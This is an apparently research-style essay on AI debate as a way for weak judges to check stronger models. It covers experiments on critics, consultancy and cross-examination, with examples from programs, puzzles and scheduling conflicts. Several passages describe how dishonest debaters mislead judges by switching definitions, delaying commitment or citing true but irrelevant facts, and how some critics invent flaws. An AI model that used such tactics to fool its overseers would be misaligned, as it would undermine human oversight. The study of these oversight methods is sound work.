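Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of agents build whole web applications. Most of the 1,440 failed checks were due to missing or incomplete features, and only 2.6% were due to faulty connections between parts. Another 11% failed because something they depended on, such as a login page, was broken, and one fault of this kind could block up to 14 checks. The agents exchanged progress reports every four minutes and had three rounds to build and repair their work, so they had more chances to fix mismatches.

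Unit errors still occur. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering work, describes four failed attempts at tasks that involve more than one program. In one, the agent corrected a unit error, but the error came back after a crash and a second import. Another attempt used SolidWorks, a drawing program, and Abaqus, which calculates stresses. The analysis finished, but the model wrongly represented the load as a pressure.

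### How the interface is written down

What a critic needs to show depends on how the two sides recorded their agreement.

Nobody needs to debate which unit a module uses if its programmers recorded the unit in a form that a machine can check. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, can refuse to connect a module that sends text to one that expects a number. Some programming languages can check units in the same way and treat adding pounds to newtons as an error. But programs easily lose this protection when they exchange files. The Orbiter's programs would have needed a unit beside each number and a check when the navigation software read it.

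Automatic checks also miss conflicts between things of the same type. Chacón Sartori's program detected when one agent used a list and the other a dictionary, but not when both used dictionaries and gave the same item different names. It also raised false alarms. When the agents had full descriptions, 13 of the 23 classes it flagged did not fail, because the two halves of a class can store data differently and still work together.

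If the agreement exists only in prose, as it did for the Orbiter, the witness is a sentence and a piece of code. The judge has to understand both, and the defender may dispute what the sentence means. "Newton seconds" leaves little room for dispute, but a requirement such as "store the result efficiently" would be much harder to use.

If nobody wrote the agreement down, the critic may need evidence of what the designers intended. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents working on Jinja, a tool for producing web pages. Jinja has a function that groups items, and one agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The agents exchanged more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One agent said that the option should be off by default, while the other reported that it was on. Quoting both messages shows that the agents disagree, but not which is right. To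 show that, the critic also needs to quote Jinja's existing sorting function, which treats capital and small letters as the same. This is good evidence but not proof, since a designer might want the two functions to behave differently.

A critic can sometimes show that a system is broken without knowing what its designers intended. If one program writes pounds and another reads newtons, the system is broken whichever unit they had in mind. Repairing it does require knowing which unit they intended. In another of Chacón Sartori's experiments, an agent tried to combine two conflicting halves of a class into one that worked. Its classes passed 53% of their tests when it had only the methods' names and inputs, and adding a list of the conflicts did not help. They passed 89% when it had the full description.

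Unwritten agreements may become more common as agents work together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that engineers normally fix an interface when they design a system, whereas one agent's interface with another is whatever text it produces.

### When the order of steps is wrong

Some modules agree about every value but fail because their code runs in the wrong order. One of the merged programs in CooperBench was a version of Pillow, a library for handling images. While its main file is loading, line 60 loads a second file. Line 45 of the second file then tries to get something from the main file, which hasn't finished loading, and the program crashes. Each line is reasonable on its own, so the witness is both lines and the order in which they run. If the loop of files loading each other passed through ten files, the witness would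 need a line from each.

Programs that run at the same time are harder to check. Suppose an account holds $100 and two programs each add $10. Each reads the balance, adds 10 and writes the result. If both read the balance before either writes, both write $110, and one deposit is lost. The witness is the sequence read, read, write, write. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and perhaps only one of these causes a failure. Once the critic has found it, the judge only has to follow 20 steps.

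A failure that takes thousands of steps is too long for the judge to follow, so the critic can instead commit to what the computer's memory contains after each step. If the sequence is wrong, the defender points to a step that does not follow from the one before, and the judge checks only that step. The defender can also argue that the sequence could never happen, for example because the first program locks the account until it has finished, but then has to quote the line that locks it.

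## A wrong program and one failing input: does the judge check?

A program is wrong if it gives the wrong output for even one input, so a critic can prove the flaw by naming that input, though a single input can't prove a program correct in the same way. The judge checks by working through the program on the failing input and comparing the result with the right answer.

This only works if the judge does the tracing. A judge might instead skim the critic's message and go by how convincing it sounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested what AI judges do in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges could read the whole problem and answer, so the experiment is about checking an exhibit, not finding one in an artifact too long to read.

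### Five pairs of models

In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote and defended an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For three pairs, the answers were programs for 976 contest problems, and hidden tests could check the programs. For the other two, the answers were solutions to 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A solution counts as correct only if every cell is right.

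The critic read the answer, decided whether it was correct and gave reasons. The defender and the critic then made two speeches each. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the defender argues for the answer and nobody replies. They also tried showing the judge just the answer, or just the answer and the critic's first message.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy gives a high score to a judge who approves everything when most answers are correct. The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right, and the share of the answers deserving that verdict that received it. It is low if either fraction is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct. A judge who approves them all is 70% accurate but has an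 F1 score of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who catches 20 of the 30 wrong programs and rejects 5 correct ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.81.

The table shows how often the judge and the critic were wrong, and how many more points of macro-F1 the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge wrong, answer alone | Judge wrong, consultancy | Judge wrong, debate | Critic wrong | Gain in macro-F1 |
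|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 19% | 8% | 9% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 30% | 19% | 22% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 25% | 24% | 22% | 24% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, and the last two results are consistent with no effect. Where it helped, it mostly reduced approvals of wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rejections of correct answers changed by less than 3 points. This makes sense because only a wrong answer has a short witness for the critic to show.

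A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, objected that macro-F1 can make debate look better than it is. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random, one approving half of them and the other 90%. Both are right half the time, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and about 0.40. A judge could therefore appear to improve just by approving fewer answers. However, the first three judges in the table also had error rates 7 to 11 percentage points lower with debate, which mostly answers the objection.

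The size of the gain is less certain. For the programs, the researchers instructed the judge to distrust the defender and construct its own tests. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen judge did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the researchers kept the original instructions but used the debaters' own model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points.

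### A better critic, and a judge who does the work

Elasky and colleagues think debate needs a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that tests what the critic says instead of summarising it.

The table supports the first condition. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did with the answer alone, while in the other two it made about as many. All the debaters were better at marking answers than at producing them, including the two that didn't help their judges, so this advantage is not enough to make debate helpful.

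For the second condition, Claude Opus read a sample of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. These are the rates for verdicts that turned out to be right:

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
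| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges did much less checking once a critic had reviewed the answer. They tended to treat the review as testimony.

I would put less weight on this second condition than on the first.

The two conditions failed together in both unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't separate them. In the three successful pairs, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so copying the critic's verdict without checking would have worked about as well. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking, and this did not make it less accurate. No human reviewed the labels.

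But copying the critic worked only because these critics had no reason to deceive anyone. The critic was free to agree with the defender, and both could win. The same reader complained that this was less a debate than a "scaffolded grader". If untrusted models were really competing, a judge who copied the critic would be letting the critic decide the outcome.

Consistent with this friendly arrangement, the critics' errors were mostly agreeing with a wrong answer, which happened in 7% to 20% of cases. A critic with more to gain from finding flaws would probably miss fewer and invent more. Some critics already invented flaws, objecting to a correct program in 3% to 11% of cases. One critic traced a correct program, skipped the line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the defender pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace.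 A judge can settle this dispute by reading the skipped line, but not by comparing how confident the two sound.

Elasky and Nakasako had gotten mostly negative results in February 2026 with weaker models. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. When two debaters had both written wrong programs, a GPT-5-nano judge was right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing each debater defend its program separately. The judge seemed to assume that one side of an argument must be right.

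Faulty tests may also have hurt debate in their earlier work. One problem asked for a series covering a range of dates "inclusive", but its test expected nine days for 1 to 10 January instead of ten. A critic could truthfully say that a sensible program would fail that test, but a failing input shows a flaw in the program only if the expected output is right.

### Two examples and their transcripts

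Elasky and colleagues use a problem about trees to show debate working. Given two numbers, n and s, a program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the nodes except the root are directly below it. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other subtrees has one, for a total of 2n − 1.

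The program correctly rejects values of s that are too large, but it rejects small values only if they are below n. Two input numbers, n = 3 and s = 3, are enough to prove it wrong. Given these, it answers "Yes" and prints a tree whose subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 5, which is the smallest possible sum for n = 3, so the right answer is "No".

A judge who saw only the program retraced the examples in the problem and one easy case, then approved it. After the debate, the judge traced n = 3, s = 3 and rejected it. In the full transcript in the paper, the critic concluded that the program was correct and had even tried n = 2, s = 2, which the program gets wrong, and marked it as passed. In the blog post, Elasky and colleagues nevertheless credit the critic with giving a concrete failing case.

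While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the 2n − 1 minimum and began to suspect a bug, but it kept defending the program because its instructions told it not to change its position. This private reasoning ended up in the transcript. The defender replied to it, so the judge could probably see it too and may have got the idea from it. But the judge chose n = 3, s = 3 itself, and wrote that the critic had missed the bug.

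Much the same happened in the paper's successful puzzle example. The defender's grid contained two copies of the input grid, but the judge found only one copy in each of the five worked examples. The critic noticed the second copy but dropped the objection because it couldn't say what should be there instead. The judge returned to the objection and rejected the grid. In both cases, the judge successfully followed up a lead that the critic had abandoned, so neither case shows a critic's witness persuading a judge.

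The example of debate failing is a problem from the contest site Codeforces. It concerns the points with whole-number coordinates that lie within distance n of the origin. A route moves one unit at a time, up, down, left or right. The task is to find the fewest points that must be blocked so that no route leads from inside the circle to outside. The answers for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16. The defender's program returned 4 times the smallest power of two that is at least n, which fits all three.

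The judge was right to reject the critic's claim that the program fails when n = 0. The program in the transcript has a special case that correctly prints 1 for that input, and the critic had misread the program as printing 4n. Elasky and colleagues instead report that the critic was correct and that the judge invented the special case.

The program is wrong all the same. For n = 4 it prints 16, while the solution in *CF 392A Blocked Points*, a programmer's blog post, gives 20. A critic could have proved that 16 is too few with five pairs of neighbouring points:

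- (0,4) and (0,5)
- (1,3) and (1,4)
- (2,3) and (2,4)
- (3,2) and (4,2)
- (3,1) and (4,1)

The first point in each pair is inside the circle and the second is outside, so at least one of them has to be blocked. Rotating the picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives 15 more pairs. No two of the 20 pairs share a point, so at least 20 points are blocked.

Nobody in the debate mentioned n = 4, and the critic accepted the defender's formula as the right answer for every n. The judge tested the program, but it took the expected outputs from the same formula. The judge's table gives 64 as the right answer for n = 10, while the blog post's solution gives 56. In the tree problem, however, the judge added up the subtree sizes itself.

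On the puzzles, at least 89% of the wrong approvals came from judges accepting the defender's rule and checking the grid against it. On the programs, judges often tested only the cases that the debaters had supplied. So a judge needs to check the work against a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the debater whose work is in question.

A judge can also err by being overzealous. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that the program overwrote the last entry of a list, but the line just above the one it quoted prevents that.

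### Why more rounds added little

In the three successful pairs, the speeches after the critic's first message rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of the answers. The later speeches influenced the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more. They turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

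This is expected when a witness is short, because once the judge has traced a failing input, there is nothing left to argue about. The debaters also had little chance to narrow a dispute, because they spoke at the same time and didn't have to answer questions. The result is therefore little evidence about claims such as the count of primes, where no single exhibit proves the error and each round halves the range in dispute. It also doesn't cover two conflicting passages in a novel, where the defender may need a turn to quote a third that reconciles them.

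### Fact checks that made judges worse

A judge who checks only part of a case can do worse than one who checks nothing. In a small experiment from April 2026, a language model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to another's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and one for a plausible wrong answer.

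The debaters could read the description, but the judge could not. The judge could ask another model a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a particular statement, and that model replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Every setting had 318 debates except the last, which had 39.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
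|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The larger judge was wrong more than four times as often with one or two checks as with none. The smaller judge's error rate rose less, and its rise with a single check could be due to chance.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the checking model marked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater as false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The checking model answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and the judge's confidence in the honest side fell.

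About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes happened in another way. The judge asked about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. For example, the blockade did cut off a country's supply of tin, but that doesn't settle whether that country's economy ended up stronger or weaker than its rival's.

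A failing input doesn't have this weakness, because a correct trace of it is enough to show that the program is wrong. A confirmed fact about the blockade is only one piece of evidence, and the judge still has to decide how much it matters. Letting each debater choose which of the opponent's statements to check might help, since the honest debater knows which of them are false. The experiment didn't try this.

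One person ran the experiment on a small budget with models that were already old. The first kind of mistake came largely from a poor checking model. Without checks, the larger judge had an error rate of 1.9%, which suggests that the honest side was easy to recognise, leaving more room for checks to add errors than to remove them. Stronger judges would probably choose better questions, but people also tend to trust a speaker after confirming one of the speaker's facts.

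## A schedule that fails only when all its parts are combined

One failing input can prove a program wrong, and two quotations can make a strong case against a novel. Some plans contain a contradiction that no such small exhibit can show. Suppose a building plan has three rules, each in a different chapter:

- The foundation starts at least 30 days after the permit.
- The steel frame arrives at least 40 days after the foundation starts.
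- The frame arrives at most 60 days after the permit.

Under the first two rules, the frame can't arrive until at least 70 days after the permit, but the third allows only 60. The builder can still meet any two of the rules, so a critic who quotes only two hasn't shown a flaw in the plan. Without the third rule, the frame can arrive on day 70. Without the second, the foundation can start on day 30 and the frame can arrive on day 60. Without the first, the foundation can start on day 20 and the frame can again arrive on day 60.

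The three rules are a *minimal conflicting set*, meaning a set of statements that cannot all hold together but can if any one is dropped. A critic must quote the whole set to prove such a conflict with an exhibit. If a plan contains several such sets, the smallest one determines the witness size.

### Adding up the rules around a loop

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, give a general test for rules of this kind. They write each rule as an upper limit on the time from one event to another, Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ a, which means that event j comes at most a days after event i. A minimum gap becomes a negative limit in the opposite direction. If the foundation starts at least 30 days after the permit, then the permit comes "at most −30 days after" the foundation. Each limit becomes an arrow between two events:

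| Rule | Arrow | Limit in days |
|---|---|---|
| Frame at most 60 days after permit | permit → frame | 60 |
| Frame at least 40 days after foundation | frame → foundation | −40 |
| Foundation at least 30 days after permit | foundation → permit | −30 |

The arrows form a loop, and the limits around it add up to −10. A set of such rules can be met if and only if no loop has a negative total, a theorem that Dechter and colleagues credit to several earlier papers.

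The first half of the proof adds the three inequalities, which cancels every date and leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −10. The second half shows that a working schedule exists if no loop is negative. In that case, there is a shortest route along the arrows from the starting event to every other event, and the schedule sets each event's date to the length of its route. This meets every rule because the shortest route to event j can't be longer than the shortest route to event i plus the arrow from i to j. These are the latest dates the rules allow, and a similar calculation gives the earliest. If the builder extends the deadline for the frame from 60 days to 75, the loop adds up to 5. The foundation can then start between day 30 and day 35, and the frame can arrive between day 70 and day 75.

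A computer can find a negative loop quickly, and a judge can check it by adding up its numbers. But the loop may pass through every event in the plan. In a plan with 500 events, the critic might have to quote 500 rules, and the plan would work if any one of them were missing.

Rules that offer alternatives make the problem harder. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John goes to work by car in 30 to 40 minutes or by bus in at least 60. Fred drives in 20 to 30 minutes or takes a carpool in 40 to 50. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20 and arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Fred arrived between 8:00 and 8:10. John can't have taken the bus if Fred took the carpool. The bus gets John to work at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred left no earlier than 7:50, and the carpool would have got him to work at 8:30 or later, which is after 8:10. That conflict uses five rules and excludes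 only one of the four combinations, leaving the other three possible. A critic who claims that no combination works may need a separate loop for each, and ten choices between two options give 1,024 combinations.

### A ring of 101 rooms

Even simple rules can produce a large conflict. Suppose a hospital is renovating 101 rooms in a ring around a courtyard. Each room's crew works either days or nights, and crews in neighbouring rooms must work opposite shifts because the rooms share a power supply. That makes 101 rules, one for each pair of neighbours.

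The shifts have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of rooms because the last room ends up on the same shift as the first. Dropping any one rule turns the ring into a line, and shifts can alternate along a line, so the smallest conflicting set contains all 101 rules. If the plan states the rule once for all neighbours, a critic can quote that sentence and point out that 101 is odd. But if each room's worksheet states only that room's rule, the critic needs every worksheet.

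A critic who can question the defender needs much less. Suppose the defender claims to have a schedule and puts room 1 on days. If the shifts alternate from there, odd rooms are on days and even rooms are on nights. The critic asks about room 51, and the defender says "days", as expected, so a rule must be broken somewhere between room 51 and the return to room 1. The critic then asks about room 76, which should be on nights. The defender says "days", so a rule must be broken between rooms 51 and 76. The critic goes on to ask about rooms 63, 57, 60, 61 and 62, and the defender answers "nights", "days", "nights", "days" and "nights". Rooms 62 and 63 are both on nights, so after seven questions the judge has to read only the rule for those two rooms.

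Other answers from the defender would only have moved the clash. Each answer leaves one of the two stretches with ends that don't fit together, and the critic keeps halving that stretch.

### Conflicts that no small part contains

The ring is an example of a graph, which is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. A graph's *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colours needed to give every joined pair two different colours. If the points are jobs, the lines are clashes and the colours are shifts, the chromatic number is the number of shifts the site needs. A ring with an odd number of points needs three. When only two shifts are available, scheduling is impossible only if the graph contains an odd ring, so the halving method always works.

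With more shifts, the obstacle can be spread across the whole plan. Erdős (1962), in *On circuits and subgraphs of chromatic graphs*, proved that for every k there is an ε > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large n, there is a graph with n points and chromatic number k in which every part with εn points has chromatic number at most 3. (He rounds εn down to a whole number.)

When k = 10, a site with nine shifts cannot fit in all its jobs, yet any εn of the jobs fit into three. A critic who shows the judge εn jobs and every clash among them is therefore showing a group that could be scheduled with six shifts to spare. However, ε can be very small. A second theorem in the paper implies that it can be about 1/k³, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

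Erdős showed, without drawing an example, that random graphs with the right number of lines can have both properties. They need many colours because no large group of points is free of lines. Their small parts need at most three colours because they have fewer than one and a half lines per point, so in any such part some job clashes with at most two others. If that job is set aside, the rest contain another such job, and this continues until none are left. The jobs are then scheduled in reverse order. Each one clashes with at most two jobs already on the schedule, so one of the three shifts is free.

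Chvátal and Szemerédi proved a related result in 1988 for random rules about yes-or-no decisions. Each rule forbids one combination of, say, three decisions, such as room 4 on days, room 9 on nights and the crane on Monday. As the number of decisions grows, the probability that some set of decisions satisfies every rule approaches 1 when there are few rules per decision, and 0 when the number of rules per decision is above a certain threshold. For rules about three decisions, Beame, Karp and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, place the threshold between 3.003 and 4.598 rules per decision.

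The theorem concerns proofs by *resolution*, a method that takes two statements of the form "A or x" and "B or not x", concludes "A or B", and repeats this step until it reaches a contradiction. Beame and colleagues state that if the number of rules per decision, Δ, is fixed at any value above the threshold, there is a constant κ > 0 such that every resolution proof of the conflict almost certainly has at least 2^(κn) lines, where n is the number of decisions.

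It follows that no small group of the rules conflicts. A group of s rules involves at most 3s decisions, which allow at most 2^(3s) combinations. If the group conflicts, every combination breaks at least one of its rules, and checking them all can be written as a resolution proof with fewer than 2^(3s+1) lines. Since every proof has at least 2^(κn) lines, s must be greater than (κn − 1)/3. The minimum size of a conflicting group therefore grows at least in proportion to n.

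Badly overloaded plans are easier to fault. Beame and colleagues proved that when each rule involves three decisions, the shortest resolution proof almost certainly has at most 2^(cn/Δ) lines, for some constant c. With more rules, a few of them are more likely to clash.

These theorems show that large, spread-out conflicts are unavoidable in some plans, but not how common such conflicts are in practice. Both concern large random structures, and their constants may be tiny. People write building plans with some order of work in mind, and many real conflicts are probably small, like the one among the permit, the foundation and the frame.

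### When nobody can show that no schedule works

A working schedule is an obvious witness for the claim "some schedule works", but the claim "no schedule works" is about every possible schedule, and for rules with alternatives it may have no short proof. If every claim of this kind had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class.

Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. *Resolution Lower Bounds for Refutation Statements* (2019) traces the study of proof lengths to Cook and Reckhow, who proposed it as a way to separate them. Haken later proved the first exponential lower bound on the length of resolution proofs, but stronger methods could still have short proofs where resolution doesn't. Pudlák writes in *Proofs, computational complexity, and games* (2025) that random formulas "seem hard" to prove. Whether ordinary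 textbook logic, known as a *Frege system*, has short proofs of all true formulas is still open.

In a debate, the critic doesn't need such a proof. The defender claims the plan can work, so it must commit to a complete schedule. If no schedule works, this one breaks at least one rule. The critic goes through the rules once, finds a broken one, and shows the judge that rule and the few schedule entries that break it. The judge reads perhaps three or four lines, even if the smallest conflicting set contains thousands of rules.

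The critic has refuted only one schedule. The verdict that no schedule works also assumes that the defender, who had every reason to present a working schedule, would have found one if it existed. The debate can therefore more easily reject a good plan than accept a bad one. It rejects a good plan whenever the defender can't find a working schedule, but it accepts a bad plan only if the critic overlooks a broken rule or the judge misreads one.

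That is a serious risk, because finding a schedule can be very hard. In experiments that Beame and colleagues discuss, search programs solved random problems easily when there were few rules, but the work rose steeply near the threshold. An honest defender is therefore most likely to lose on a plan that works but has little slack. Usually the plan's author would already have a schedule, having built the plan around it, so nobody would need to search for one again.

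A defender could also make one slip in an otherwise sound schedule. It seems fair to allow a correction, but with unlimited corrections the critic might never get to a final answer. In the ring, 202 different schedules break only one rule, two for each pair of neighbours, and the defender could switch from one to the next after each objection.

### A liar who has decided nothing

In the ring, it was enough that the defender couldn't take back an answer. With other conflicts, a liar has much more room to make up the schedule during the questioning.

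Suppose 101 lorries must deliver to a site in 100 time slots, with no two in the same slot. A defender who chooses each arrival time only when the critic asks for it can name a free slot for the first 100 lorries and gets caught only on the last. But if the defender has written down all 101 times in advance, at least two lorries must share a slot, and a critic who knows the list can ask about those two.

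Logicians have studied this kind of questioning since the 1990s. *How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) describes a game in which one player claims to know a case where a true formula fails, and the other tries to expose the lie. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2010) presents the game as a criminal trial. Sam the Spoiler makes the false claim, and Pavel the Prover asks him yes-or-no questions until two or more of his answers contradict each other so plainly that a jury that knows almost no logic can see it.

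The main result of Pudlák and Buss is that Pavel needs a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest proof. Ben-Sasson and Harsha explain how Pavel can use a proof with S lines. He asks whether all the lines are true in Sam's supposed case. Sam has to say no, because the last line is the formula that he says is false. Pavel then repeatedly halves the range of lines he is searching until he finds one that Sam calls false after accepting every line before it. That line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, so a few more questions expose the contradiction. This takes about log₂ S questions. Conversely, a questioning plan that always succeeds within r questions can be turned into a proof of size about 2^r.

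The kind of question matters too. The lorry problem takes 101 questions if the critic can ask only about individual lorries. If the critic can ask how many lorries arrive in the first 50 slots, the answer identifies a half with more lorries than slots. The critic can then split that half in the same way, and after seven such questions is left with one slot that has at least two lorries. The critic then asks which lorries they are. The judge has to check only a few sums.

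For random rules, nobody knows of questions that work so well. If the critic may ask only about single decisions, a liar who makes up answers as the debate goes on can survive almost κn questions, with the same κ as in Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem, because a shorter questioning plan would give a resolution proof shorter than the theorem allows. The critic would therefore have to ask about a fixed share of all the decisions, and by then the debate has lost its main advantage. If the liar has fixed every decision beforehand, the critic can quote one broken rule.

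### Cross-examination

A committed schedule may be too long to write down, and a debater's argument usually includes details the debater has not spelled out. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano et al., 2020) introduced *cross-examination* to make debaters commit to these details anyway. In its experiments, people debated physics puzzles, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

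Informal debates fell well short of this. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask another question in return. Stricter formats narrowed the debate to one claim at a time, but a dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguity. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater could rarely explain the switch in 250 characters.

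In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what happened later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. The debater can ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge any of the answers.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a count of primes. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the debater claims that five of them are up to 10, and then that two of those are "between 5 and 10". The count is two only if it includes both 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of the dishonest debater what "between" means. If the copy excludes 5, there is only one prime in the range and the claim is false. If it includes 5, the two parts overlap and their counts don't add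 up to the total.

If a lying defender has already fixed a schedule, its copies give the same answers every time, and the critic can go straight to the broken rule. Otherwise, its copies tend to give conflicting answers, which the critic can show to the judge. For example, the critic could ask one copy about lorry 17 and another about lorry 63. The copies can't coordinate to keep the lorries apart unless the defender had already chosen their slots.

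In theory, this takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a witness that may be exponentially long and can be checked in time proportional to its length. No judge could read such a witness, but a debater who has committed to one can answer questions about any part of it. The argument assumes that the honest debater knows how the opponent's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of each other.

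There is little practical evidence. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they don't report success rates with and without it, and they tested their rules mostly among themselves. Their debaters were people, so they had to imitate the copying. In one version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If someone suspects that an opponent has changed a definition to suit the moment, the opponent's partner comes back, sees only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question. The accuser's partner then tries to guess which answer came from the person who had been outside, and a correct guess wins the debate.

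Language models are easier to copy than people, but every copy can be evasive, for example by always replying that a question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope that showing the judge this reply would stop the debater from relying on the point later, but they admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed. Cross-examination also doesn't help when neither debater knows which part of an argument is wrong.

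### Commitment in debates about images

The clearest measurement of commitment comes from the 2018 digit experiment, where making the liar commit raised the honest agent's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues also ran the game with four pixels instead of six and recorded who moved first:

| Pixels shown | First to move | Honest agent wins, liar not committed | Honest agent wins, liar committed |
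|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest agent | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest agent | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Being free to change its story helped the liar most when the honest agent moved first and the liar last. With four pixels, the honest agent then won only 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's 48.2% accuracy on four random pixels. Making the liar commit to one story raised the honest agent's win rate by 33 percentage points.

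The comparison isolates the effect of commitment well because the two versions differ only in whether the liar has to choose a false digit before the first pixel or can wait until the end. In both versions, the liar wins if the judge finds that digit more likely than the true one after the last pixel.

Irving and colleagues also played a game with people, in which two debaters, but not the judge, saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent more details, and eventually one of them concerns a pixel that Alice can reveal. In their informal games, they found it extremely difficult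 to lie.

Kovařík has since used debate to train an image classifier, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). A later group repeated the digit experiment with a stronger comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells, showed the judge four, and compared debate with consultancy, where one agent chooses all the cells. They also used pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles.

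When the judge was trained only on random cells, the strongest consultants exploited its weaknesses, and debate led to the right label 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than consultancy did. But averaging the judge's predictions over every possible choice of four cells worked almost as well as debate at its best. When the researchers trained the judge on the cells that the agents chose, debate had no clear advantage. On the digits, with the agents' claims visible to the judge, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The opponent in debate seems mainly to have stopped the first agent from exploiting a judge trained only on random cells.

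The first agent in these games always named a label in advance, so the games don't retest the 2018 comparison, but they do show that it matters whether the opponent must commit too. In one version, the opponent also had to name a label in advance and could choose the same one. The two agents often agreed, and then neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. Trained judges who saw only the cells identified about 58% of the digits, slightly fewer than a judge shown random cells. When the opponent could attack the first agent's answer without offering its own, the figure was 92% with two turns and 85% with four. The problem disappeared when the judges could also see which labels the agents had named.

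## A long proof with one wrong step that nobody can find

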